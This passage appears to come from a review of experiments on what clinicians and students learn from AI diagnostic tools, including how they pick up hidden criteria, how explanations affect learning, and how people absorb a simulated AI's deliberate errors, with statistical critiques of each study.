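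These figures are invented, apart from the students' accuracy, and real learning would not be spread at random. A student might pick up the AI's sound criteria and miss its odd ones, or the reverse. But under these assumptions, a 20-scan test would contain only two of the AI's errors, far too few to reveal a ten-point loss. To find inherited errors, researchers have to choose test cases that would expose them, as Vicente and colleagues did when they gave students an AI with a deliberate fault.

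### A criterion that only the AI knew

Federico Cabitza and Lucia Vicente (2026) tested whether students could learn from an AI something that nobody had taught them. Their paper shares its main title, *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, with the 2025 experiment on the faulty AI. They gave 289 medical students a simulated diagnostic task in which some diagnoses depended on a criterion available only to the AI. The design assumes that students who could later diagnose those cases alone had worked out the criterion from the AI's output.

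One group received the AI's advice alone, and another also saw how confident the AI was. A third group learned after each case whether their own decision and the AI's had been correct. All three groups then judged 70 cases without the AI. Thirty of these depended on the hidden criterion, and the other 40 could be diagnosed from criteria the students already knew. The table gives the unaided results, including the reanalysed figures for the hidden-criterion cases from Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues.

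| Support during the first phase | Students | Hidden criterion (30 cases) | Known criteria (40 cases) | All 70 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 70 | 48.0% | 78.3% | 65.3% |
| Advice and confidence | 94 | 46.2% | 80.1% | 65.5% |
| Feedback | 57 | 55.8% | 74.2% | 66.3% |

On the hidden-criterion cases, students who had feedback scored 7.8 points higher than those who had advice alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 15.1 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Students who had feedback also scored 9.6 points higher than those who had advice and confidence, with an interval from 3.1 to 16.1. Adjusting for students' performance on ten cases before the AI was introduced barely changed either estimate.

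Cabitza and Vicente interpret the difference as a transfer of diagnostic knowledge. On average, students with feedback got 16.7 of the 30 hidden-criterion cases right, compared with 14.4 for students with advice alone. They also got about 1.6 more of the other 40 cases wrong, which cancelled most of the gain.

### Learning the criterion, or just saying "positive" more often

The main objection, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raised in October 2026, is that the right answer to every hidden-criterion case was "positive". A student who had learned nothing about the criterion could therefore improve on these cases by answering "positive" more often, and would have scored 100 per cent on them by always doing so.

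Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two possibilities. It describes a person by how well she tells two kinds of case apart and by how much evidence she needs before saying yes. The usual measure of how well she tells them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of positive cases that she calls positive, F is the share of negative cases that she calls positive, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who only becomes more willing to call cases positive raises both H and F, while d′ stays the same.

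The experiment measured only H for the hidden criterion, so the published result cannot show whether students with feedback learned anything about it. That would also require F, measured in patients who look the same on the known criteria but lack the hidden one. Suppose students who had advice alone called 30 per cent of such patients positive. With an H of 48.0 per cent, their d′ would be about 0.47. If students with feedback also called 30 per cent positive, their H of 55.8 per cent would give a d′ of 0.67, and they would have learned something. But if they called 37 per cent positive, their d′ would still be about 0.47, and they would have learned nothing about the criterion.

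Students with feedback did worse on the remaining 40 cases, as one would expect if they were saying "positive" too readily and many of those patients were negative. For example, if half of those patients were negative and the whole drop in accuracy came from them, wrong "positive" answers would have risen by about 8 points compared with the advice group, almost exactly as much as correct ones rose on the hidden-criterion cases. But students who had partly learned the hidden criterion might also have applied it where it didn't belong, which would produce the same pattern. Adding patients to the final test who lacked the hidden criterion but were matched on everything else would have shown which explanation was right.

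Another weakness is that Cabitza and Vicente assigned students to groups by month of birth, following a plan fixed in advance, rather than at random. There is no obvious strong reason why students born in one month should diagnose better than those born in another. But birth month does affect how old a student is relative to her classmates, and anyone who knows a student's birth month can tell which group she will join before she enrols. Random assignment would have avoided both problems. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose these comparisons knowing that the original paper had reported differences there, so their reanalysis is not a fresh test.

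### Does bare output teach?

In Cabitza and Vicente's experiment, students who had only the advice got about half the hidden-criterion cases right. This does not show that advice alone teaches nothing, because students who didn't know the criterion would not necessarily score 50 per cent. Their score would depend on how readily they called patients positive. A cautious student might call nearly all these patients negative and score close to zero, while one who leans towards "positive" would score far above half.

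The spread of the scores is also evidence against guessing. If every student had tossed a coin for each of the 30 cases, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 9 points, but it was 22 points among students who had advice alone. Some of them must have called most of these patients positive and others very few, either because they had learned different things from the AI or because they started with different habits.

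The natural baseline is students who never had the AI. The reanalysis covers the 221 students in the three AI groups and leaves out the other 68, so it shows only that students with feedback answered differently from the other AI users. The average effect of advice alone would be 18 percentage points if students without any AI would have called 30 per cent of the hidden-criterion patients positive, and zero if they would have called 48 per cent positive.

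Feedback after every case also makes it harder to tell what students learned from the AI, because they might have found the hidden criterion from the correct answers alone. Showing that the AI taught them would require a comparison group that received the same feedback on the same cases but no advice. Judging by the earlier research on cues, such feedback would also help less on a ward than in a simple task.

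Feedback may also have helped by making the AI believable. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, people learn when an outcome surprises them. Without feedback, a student may be surprised by the AI's "positive" verdict but think it is mistaken, which gives her no reason to look for a new criterion. She has a reason once feedback confirms that the AI was right. If so, people who already trust the AI can learn from its output without feedback, and a clinician's trust in a tool would affect how much she learns of its associations as well as how often she follows its advice.

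The lung experiments are better evidence that output can teach without an explanation, because He and colleagues compared students who had seen the AI with students who had not. The experiment with the faulty AI, which also gave no feedback, also supports this, but its students only had to change their cutoff for something they were already looking at, whereas Cabitza and Vicente's students had to discover that something else mattered. It is plausible that a tool can more easily change how much weight a clinician gives to a familiar sign than teach her a sign she has never noticed. The reduced lung display would fall between these two cases, since it pointed to the nodule but not to the feature that made it suspicious.

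### When help during practice leaves no trace

Being given correct answers can greatly improve performance without producing measurable learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) studied high-school mathematics classes in which students practised with an ordinary chatbot, a version designed as a tutor, or no AI. Minutes later, the students took an exam without AI on matching problems.

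During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 13.7 percentage points and the tutor by 36.1. In the exam, compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 points lower and those who had used the tutor scored 0.4 points lower. The tutor group's difference was not statistically significant.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the evidence for harm was weaker than it had looked. The data covered 2,848 student sessions but only 44 classrooms, and every student in a classroom had the same kind of help. In six of the 13 classrooms with the ordinary chatbot, the teacher taught no classroom in another group, which makes the chatbot's effect hard to separate from the teacher's. Using methods suited to so few classrooms, they estimated an interval from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5 for the ordinary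 chatbot, and from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 3.3 for the tutor.

So the tutor's benefit during practice was at least ten times the largest exam benefit consistent with the data. Hospitals should be equally careful about treating good results with a tool switched on as evidence of learning. The mathematics experiment does not contradict the lung experiments, though, because the students had different things to learn. A student who gets the solution to one equation has finished that exercise but may need to understand several steps to solve the next, whereas a student who sees a nodule and its probability can use the same association on the next scan.

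In another setting, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning not cheating* that people wrote better unaided after practising with AI. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues found that help from a language model improved people's logical reasoning, but they remained bad at estimating how well they had done. People may also misjudge how much they have learned, so a hospital that wants to know what its clinicians have learned from a tool would do better to test them than to ask them.

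### How long the learning lasts

A student who reads scans better ten minutes after using an AI may have lost the skill a month later. Brooklyn Corbett and Jason Tangen (2026) followed people for longer in *AI tutors vs. tenacious myths*, an experiment on correcting false beliefs about psychology. They recruited 375 people who firmly held such a belief. A third discussed it with an AI that tried to correct it, a third read an accurate textbook passage, and a third chatted with an AI about something neutral. Everyone rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and immediately after the session, and again after ten days and two months.

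Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed the belief with the AI rated it 36.6 points lower than those who had the neutral chat, after adjustment for their earlier ratings. The gap was 29.6 points after ten days and 20.8 after two months. Compared with the textbook readers, the AI group's ratings were 9.8 points lower at first and 8.2 points lower after two months. Reading accurate text therefore had much of the same effect as a single conversation with an accurate AI.

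The gap between the AI group and the neutral group shrank by 15.8 points, but only part of this seems to be due to people forgetting what the AI told them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues looked at the groups separately and found that belief rose by 6.0 points in the AI group and fell by 9.8 points in the neutral group, although nobody had corrected the neutral group. Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's strongest false belief, and an unusually high rating tends to be lower the next time even if nothing happens. A fifth of the neutral group had also dropped out by two months, more than in the other groups, so the exact split is uncertain.

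A false belief that someone can state and argue about differs from the skill of recognising dangerous nodules, and may fade at a different rate. But a follow-up of students trained on scans could be misread in the same way. If the students who never had the AI improve during two months of hospital placements, the gap between the groups will narrow even if the AI-trained students have forgotten nothing.

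## Experiments on naming the signal for the clinician

Students who saw the reduced lung display had to work out for themselves what made a nodule suspicious. Researchers can instead look for the feature a model relies on and tell people about it. This could spare learners a lot of guessing, and it lets experts check the feature before anyone learns it.

### Sun damage around a skin lesion

In an early example from dermatology, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to sort close-up images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses (*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*). One was pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth that results from years of sun exposure and can become cancerous. The group's earlier work had shown that doctors often misdiagnose it, which was one reason AI outperformed them.

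The researchers made heat maps showing which parts of each image contributed most to the network's prediction. The lesion usually contributed more than the skin around it. But the skin's contribution relative to the lesion's was larger in predictions of actinic keratosis, where it averaged 0.48, than in predictions of the other diagnoses, where it averaged 0.32.

A heat map shows where a signal is but not what it is, so Tschandl and colleagues used their knowledge of the disease to interpret the signal as sun damage. Sun damage causes actinic keratoses, so the skin around them always shows it, and doctors who concentrate on the lesion may miss this clue. The interpretation is plausible, but a more direct test would be to edit the sun damage out of the images and see whether the network's predictions changed.

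Fourth-year medical students who had not learned to detect skin cancer then heard a half-hour introductory lecture and diagnosed 25 images. The lecturer taught them the clue, which was to look for sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and they took the same test again. The 189 students included in the analysis raised their accuracy on actinic keratoses from 32.5 to 47.3 per cent, without any AI on the screen. Their accuracy on all 25 images rose from 55.2 to 59.1 per cent.

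No comparison group repeated the test without hearing the clue, so practice might explain some of the gain, though probably not much. Six of the 25 images showed actinic keratoses, and improvement on those six accounts for about 3.6 points of the 3.9-point rise in overall accuracy. Practice should have helped with the other 19 images too, but students did hardly any better on them.

A more serious possibility is that students chose "actinic keratosis" more often because the lecturer had drawn attention to it. Choosing it indiscriminately would have lost them marks on other lesions, but their score on the other 19 images was stable. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a student who changes one wrong answer to another loses no marks. The same doubt applies to Cabitza and Vicente's result on the hidden criterion.

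The most informative test would use new images, including other kinds of lesion on sun-damaged skin. A student who has learned only "sun damage means actinic keratosis" would get those wrong. How misleading that rule is depends on the clinic. If sun damage surrounds every actinic keratosis and a share q of all other lesions, seeing sun damage multiplies the odds of actinic keratosis by 1/q. That is a factor of five in a clinic where a fifth of the other lesions are on sun-damaged skin, but only 1.25 in a sunny place where four fifths of them are. A student who learned the rule in the first clinic would diagnose actinic keratosis far too often in the second.

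*Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026), a commentary on AI in dermatology, cautions that studies of this kind use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed, and that public image collections contain too few patients with darker skin. The students' test also came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether they would have remembered the clue a month later.

Even so, one sentence from a lecturer produced a sizeable gain. In another part of the same study, clinicians who could see the network's probabilities while diagnosing improved by 31.5 points on this category, about twice as much as the students did. The people and images were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that naming a signal can give people a good part of a tool's benefit on one diagnosis, for as long as they remember it.

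### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Dermatologists already knew that sun damage goes with actinic keratosis. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, asked whether people could learn from a model a signal that no clinician knew. They chose the task of telling whether a patient is male or female from a photograph of the retina, which neural networks can do and ophthalmologists can't. The answer has little clinical use, since the doctor already knows the patient's sex, but it is easy to check.

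The researchers trained a network, then studied heat maps and retinal images altered to shift the network's prediction toward male or female. The "male" versions had extra vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From what they saw, the researchers wrote 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches. They tested all 14 on 100 new images, and nine held up. When they retested those nine on 400 more images, five held up again. Compared with women, men had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, greater vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

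In the first round of testing, men's optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In the second, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. If the researchers had stopped after the first round, at 100 images, they would have taught ophthalmologists to look for a difference that may not exist.

They then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and picked the male one. The participants then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation of the verified differences and 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each. Finally, they judged 100 pairs without feedback.

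| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about the level of guessing and finished well above it. There was again no comparison group, but practice without feedback could hardly have taught people which photographs were male. Some part of the training worked, but it is unclear whether it was the named features or the 50 pairs with answers.

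The size of the verified differences suggests how often someone could use them to tell a man's photograph from a woman's. If a feature follows a bell curve in each sex and the averages differ by d standard deviations, someone who measures it perfectly and always picks the photograph with more of it will be right in a proportion Φ(d/√2) of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest verified difference, in the number of branching points, was 0.30 standard deviations, which gives 58 per cent. Combining all five features in the best way would give about 65 per cent if they were unrelated, but four of them describe the same vessels, so the true figure is probably lower.

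People nevertheless reached 66 per cent by eye. Either the pairs in the test differed more than the 400 images did, or people learned something from the practice pairs that was not on the list. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving some people only the descriptions and others only the practice pairs.

Delavari and colleagues note that people ended up about as accurate as the network, and suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from it. The scores are easy to compare, because such networks are also usually scored by the proportion of male–female pairs they rank correctly. This network scored 66 per cent on one set of images and 73 per cent on another. But only a tendency to get the same pairs wrong as the network would show that people used its mapping.

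Networks trained on far more images reach 97 per cent, so most of the signal remains unnamed. Ipek Oruc, the study's senior researcher, drew the same conclusion in an account from the Centre for Brain Health in Vancouver. Like the nurse in the invented example, a clinician who learns a few named features gets a simplified version of a model.

### Explanations shown during the work

Participants in both of these studies attended a lesson, but clinicians more often see an explanation on screen beside a recommendation, while busy with patients. Developers add such explanations because clinicians ask for them, and some rules for clinical software favour tools whose reasoning a user can review. Neither fact shows that users learn from the explanations.

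In the nutrition experiments in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina compared several forms of help. They asked online volunteers which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. For each fact, people answered one question before any help, one with help and one afterwards without it. In some cases, the help came from a simulated AI that was always right. In others, people had no AI and saw whether their answer was right, with or without the explanation.

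The table shows how much people learned, measured as their improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. For instance, someone who rises from 60 to 70 per cent has gained 10 of a possible 40 points and scores 0.25.

| Form of AI help | With the AI | No AI: right or wrong, plus explanation | No AI: right or wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
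| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Each row is a separate experiment. When the AI gave a recommendation, people learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right. When it gave only the explanation, they learned about as much as people who got the explanation as feedback. They also did well on the questions they answered with the AI's help, so this format did not obviously reduce accuracy.

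The explanations were identical whether they came with a recommendation or as feedback, and the same people received both. So the low figure in the first row can't be due to an uninformative explanation or to less able volunteers. Gajos and Mamykina think people who already have an answer don't need to process the reason for it, while people who have only the fact about avocados must connect it to the meals in front of them.

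The middle row is harder to explain. These people committed to an answer before seeing the explanation, which should have made them think, but they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their own answer than to advice they are free to ignore. If so, asking clinicians to record their own judgement before the tool shows its output, a popular safeguard, may not be enough to make them learn from the tool.

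On the nurse's ward, the equivalent of "explanation only" would be a screen that points out a patient's fast breathing and leaves the nurse to judge the risk. The experiments suggest that she would learn more from this than from a screen that also gives the risk. But in the experiments, a fact about avocados nearly answered the question, while a breathing rate of 28 leaves a patient's risk much less certain. The volunteers also weren't experts, the stakes were low, and the AI was always right, so they were never given a false fact to learn. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanation-only format (0.39) than those who don't (0.26), so a tired clinician at the end of a shift might gain less than these averages suggest.

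### Explaining where the user is likely to go wrong

Leaving out the recommendation is not always practical, since it is usually what the hospital has paid for. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. Their explanation compares the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make and includes only what distinguishes the two, whereas an ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice.

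The task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI tells the user that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates is better because it does more for flexibility. It doesn't mention that pilates is gentle and is done indoors, because those points don't distinguish it from resistance training.

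The method is close to the lens model. The researchers gave each exercise a score, which is a weighted sum of how well it fits a person's fitness, goals and preferences. They fitted one set of weights to an expert's choices and another to the choices of ordinary people. The second set predicts the likely mistake. For each aspect c of the task, the explanation then depends on

w_c × (fit of the AI's choice on c − fit of the likely mistake on c)

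where w_c is the expert's weight. Aspects where this is zero are left out. The physicians in the sore-throat studies saw a graph of their own cue weights beside the model's, and had to work out what to change. Here the user gets one correction at a time, at the moment it matters.

Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups and analysed results from 628 of them. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their group's kind of help, then five more alone. The table gives accuracy on the last five questions, adjusted for accuracy on the first five.

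| Help during the 14 questions | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI choice with ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI choice compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| AI choice compared with the person's own answer | 43% |
| AI choice compared with a predicted mistake | 47% |

The predicted-mistake group did 8 points better than the group with ordinary explanations, or less than half a question out of five. Unlike the lung experiments, this experiment compared the formats directly, and the groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI. The advantage over a random alternative was smaller and could be due to chance, so it isn't certain that predicting the mistake was what helped.

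Ordinary explanations may also have taught people something. Their 7-point advantage over no AI was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the uncorrected confidence interval lay just above zero. This doesn't fit well with the nutrition experiments, in which a recommendation with an explanation had no visible effect on learning. One difference is that people chose between two meals but among seven exercises, and with seven options a person who follows a recommendation still has much to wonder about.

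The explanation format that taught people the most did not make them less likely to follow bad advice. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and people followed it on those questions 58 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. People without an AI answered the same questions correctly about twice as often as people with one (29 per cent compared with 14 per cent). A hospital therefore can't assume that an explanation that helps staff learn will also reduce automation bias.

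The researchers produced the four wrong recommendations by having the AI choose what ordinary people would choose, so its explanations in those cases supported a common misconception. People still improved overall, so the ten good explanations outweighed the four bad ones. But their answers after training may have moved towards the misconception on some kinds of question, and average accuracy would not show this.

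### Explanations from a tool that performs badly

In *Promoting Learning Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Ellenrieder, Kallina and colleagues (2023) had radiologists outline brain tumours on MRI scans with support from a system that performed either well or badly and either explained its output or didn't. The radiologists produced 690 outlines, some before and some after they saw the system's output, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

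Radiologists improved after working with the good system. Healthcare in Europe reports that their performance could decline after working with the bad system without explanations. Explanations prevented this "false learning", and some radiologists even learned from the bad system's mistakes. If this is right, a stated reason helps clinicians learn what to look for and notice when the tool is relying on the wrong thing.

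A radiologist who redraws a tumour just after seeing the system's outline may only be copying it. The 690 outlines also provide less evidence than 690 independent ones would, because outlines by the same person tend to be similar.

Radiologists are also unusually well placed to spot a bad explanation, since they can check the scan for a tumour where the system reports one, which a beginner often can't do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI. Incorrect explanations in plain text made them worse at the task, both with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone.

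### The trial in which correct explanations did not help

A trial with medical students seems to contradict the encouraging results. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

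However, according to EndoAI (2026), the students saw the explanations while answering 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, so the trial measured their accuracy with the AI's help. The harm was therefore automation bias. It may also have led to bias transmission, but only a later test without the AI could show that.

The lack of a significant benefit is also only weak evidence that correct explanations are useless. Each group had 37 students. If their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is a guess, the trial would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. It would probably have missed a gain as small as the 3.2 points that students got from annotated lung scans.

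The evidence of harm is more convincing, and there is good reason to expect harm in this group. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary that discusses the trial, notes that the students had not yet begun clinical training. They had little knowledge with which to recognise a fluent but false explanation, whereas the radiologists in the brain tumour experiment had years of experience and a scan to check.

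Other comparisons of explanation formats among clinicians share the trial's main limitation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) covers 2,020 assessments by 101 radiologists, who saw either a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses or a written chain of reasoning. This design can show which format helps radiologists most while it is on the screen, but they may learn more from a different one.

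### How expertise changes the effect

Less experienced clinicians generally gain the most from AI help while they have it. In a study by Tschandl and colleagues, 302 clinicians from 41 countries diagnosed skin lesions alone and then with AI support. Seeing a neural network's probabilities for seven diagnoses raised their average accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent. The least experienced clinicians changed 26 per cent of their diagnoses after seeing the support, while experts changed 15 per cent. Experts' accuracy rose by 13 points when they were unsure of their first answer and did not improve when they were confident.

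*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

In August 2026, researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia published a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested several forms of AI explanation for diagnosing skin disease. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that both the benefits and the risks depended on the user's expertise. Orson Xu, the lead author, said in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

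When Tschandl and colleagues altered the network's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, the typical clinician lost 6.3 points instead of gaining 9.5, and accuracy fell at every level of experience, even among experts.

These findings concern on-screen help and don't necessarily apply to learning. An expert may ignore a recommendation because she already knows the answer, but still take note of a feature she has never heard of. The retinal study supports this to some extent, because the ophthalmologists learned to recognise male eyes exactly as well as people who had never seen a retina. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sorting day-old chicks by sex, which takes professionals years to master. Once researchers identified the key feature and described it to beginners, the beginners soon did as well as the professionals. The hard part seems to be finding the signal, since anyone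 can use it once it has been pointed out.

Experts may sometimes learn a new cue less well than beginners, though, because the cues they already use can block it. The ophthalmologists had no existing cues for a patient's sex to interfere with learning. A dermatologist who already recognises most actinic keratoses by their surface might gain less from hearing about sun damage than Tschandl's students did. She would also be better prepared to notice when a patient with sun-damaged skin has a lesion other than an actinic keratosis.

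## Experiments on learning a tool's errors

The clue about sun damage was correct, so learning it helped the students. Researchers have tested what people learn from a tool that is wrong by giving them a simulated AI with a known fault, then switching the AI off and looking for the same fault in people's own answers. Most of the evidence for bias transmission comes from a single task, in which people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of coloured cells.

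### An AI with one fault

The experiment by Vicente and colleagues, used earlier as an example of a withdrawal test, involved 86 first- and third-year medical students. Their average age was about 20. Each picture contained 2,500 dark and light cells scattered at random, so no two were alike. Mostly dark cells meant disease for some students, and mostly light cells meant disease for others. Everyone had to get at least five of six practice samples right before starting, so they knew the rule and could apply it.

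The 43 students in the AI group then saw 60 pictures with the AI's advice, ten from each of six mixtures, with 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 or 80 per cent dark cells. The AI made mistakes only on the 40-per-cent samples, and none came in the first ten pictures, because an early mistake might have made the students distrust it.

While the labels were on the screen, these students got 35 per cent of the 40-per-cent samples wrong, compared with 1 per cent in the control group, an effect known as automation bias. They still got 26 per cent wrong without the AI, so about three quarters of the extra errors persisted. Without the AI, their error rate was close to zero on the clear-majority samples that it had labelled correctly, compared with 2 per cent for the controls.

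Students who repeated more of the AI's errors when working without it also rated it as more helpful (correlation 0.63) and more accurate (0.61). People may learn more from a tool they trust. Alternatively, students who agreed with the AI's mistakes had no way of noticing them, so adopting the errors may equally have led them to rate it highly.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The AI's ten mistakes can be seen either as an exception to a correct rule or as the result of a simple rule with the wrong threshold. The AI gave one diagnosis to pictures with 20 or 30 per cent dark cells and the other to all those with 40 per cent or more, as if it switched diagnosis at 35 per cent instead of 50. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a student who moved her own threshold in that direction would produce the whole pattern of results, including those on the evenly mixed samples.

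Suppose she judges the share of dark cells by eye, with errors that follow a bell curve, and switches diagnosis at a threshold t. The chance that she treats a picture with x per cent dark cells as "mostly dark" is

Φ((x − t) / s)

where s is the standard deviation of her errors and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The controls' threshold was about 50 and they got 1 per cent of the 40-per-cent samples wrong, which makes s about 4.3 percentage points. For a student with equally good eyesight to get 26 per cent of them wrong, her threshold must be about 43.

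With that threshold she would hardly ever misjudge a picture with 60 per cent dark cells, because it is 17 points from the threshold instead of 10. This could explain why the AI group did slightly better on the other samples. She would also put about 95 per cent of the evenly mixed samples in the category of the AI's error. The real figure was 76 per cent, so the students probably didn't all move their thresholds equally far. The results would fit, for example, if a quarter of them moved it below 40, a third moved it to somewhere between 40 and 50, and the rest didn't move it.

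Because there is only one input, the threshold is the whole mapping, so learning the threshold counts as learning the mapping. The students applied the AI's relation between cells and disease to samples the AI had never labelled, although nobody had told them that relation and it contradicted the rule they knew.

The students may have learned the AI's error in a cruder way, though. Because of its fault, the AI gave the same diagnosis to 40 of the 60 pictures, when it was correct for only 30. Students could have noticed only that this diagnosis was common, and tended to choose it when unsure. Researchers could check by keeping the fault but changing the mix of pictures so that the AI gave each diagnosis equally often. The difference would matter on a ward, because a nurse who had learned only that high risk is common would overestimate patients' risk regardless of their breathing rate.

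Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also object to the statistics, because the published tests treat every answer as independent even though each student gave many. On the unaided 40-per-cent samples, the AI group gave 215 answers, five per student. In the most extreme case, a quarter of the students would have got all five wrong and the others none. The answers would then count as only 43 independent ones, and the 95 per cent interval around the error rate would widen from about 20–32 per cent to about 13–39, still far above the controls' 1 per cent. The small benefit on the other samples is much less secure, because it depends on roughly a dozen mistakes in the control group, and two or three careless students could have made them all.

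### The same task with other people

The task came from Vicente and Matute, who in 2023 ran three experiments with psychology students and online volunteers. The first tested people only with the AI on. The second and third also tested them afterwards, and compared people's average error rates, which avoids treating each answer as independent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute made the AI err instead on samples with 60 per cent dark cells. The table gives error rates on the samples the AI got wrong. For 2026 it includes only the comparison group and people who were not warned that the AI might err.

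| Experiment | People | With the AI | After the AI | Comparison group, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 199 online volunteers | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 197 online volunteers | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 86 medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment | 162 online volunteers | 35% | 24% | 6% |

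The effect has therefore appeared repeatedly, though always in the same task and with Matute or Vicente among the researchers. The share of the error that people kept varied considerably.

Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably protect people from learning them. In the second 2023 experiment, 58 per cent of AI users reported seeing errors in its advice, and in the third, 81 per cent of all participants did. Among the unwarned volunteers in 2026, those who had noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at 19 per cent on average, close to the true 17 per cent. Someone can know roughly how often a tool is wrong without knowing which cases it gets wrong, and she would need to know which cases those are to work out which of her new habits to drop.

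Practising without the AI first did not protect volunteers from its errors either, at least while the AI was on. In the third experiment of 2023, half the volunteers classified 40 samples alone before they got the AI. Their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7 per cent to 37 per cent once the AI's labels appeared.

These experiments can also show whether people shifted their threshold towards the AI's. If they did, they should make more mistakes on one side of the true dividing line and fewer on the other, and the two sides should swap when the AI errs in the opposite direction. The table gives unaided error rates from the third experiment of each paper. In the 2023 experiment, the people without AI are the volunteers who worked alone first.

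| Dark cells in the sample | AI wrong at 40%: after AI | AI wrong at 40%: no AI | AI wrong at 60%: after AI | AI wrong at 60%: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 40% | 33% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 4% | 24% | 6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

A moved threshold would produce this pattern. When the AI was wrong at 40 per cent, people who had used it also made a few mistakes at 30 per cent, where its advice had been correct, and made fewer mistakes than the others at 60 per cent. When the AI was wrong at 60 per cent, the pattern reversed. Several of these differences are only a few points and could individually be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why they all reversed when the AI's error was at 60 per cent instead of 40.

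This bears on Vicente and Matute's other explanation from 2023, that people need time to regain full attention after the AI is turned off. Inattentive people should make more mistakes on both sides of the line, and they should improve as their attention returns. In the third 2023 experiment, however, the error rate did not fall detectably from the first half of the 40 unaided samples to the second.

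These experiments don't show how long the new threshold lasts. The unaided samples came directly after the aided ones, and the whole task took about 13 minutes in the 2026 experiment. Vicente and colleagues recommend retesting people after a break. A student might return to the taught rule as soon as she rereads it, or the next morning without any reminder.

### How small biases grow

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, started with a much smaller fault than that of an AI that is wrong about every sample of one kind. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" for 53 per cent.

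Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as sad, because always choosing the slightly more common label is the most accurate strategy when the labels are unrelated to the faces.

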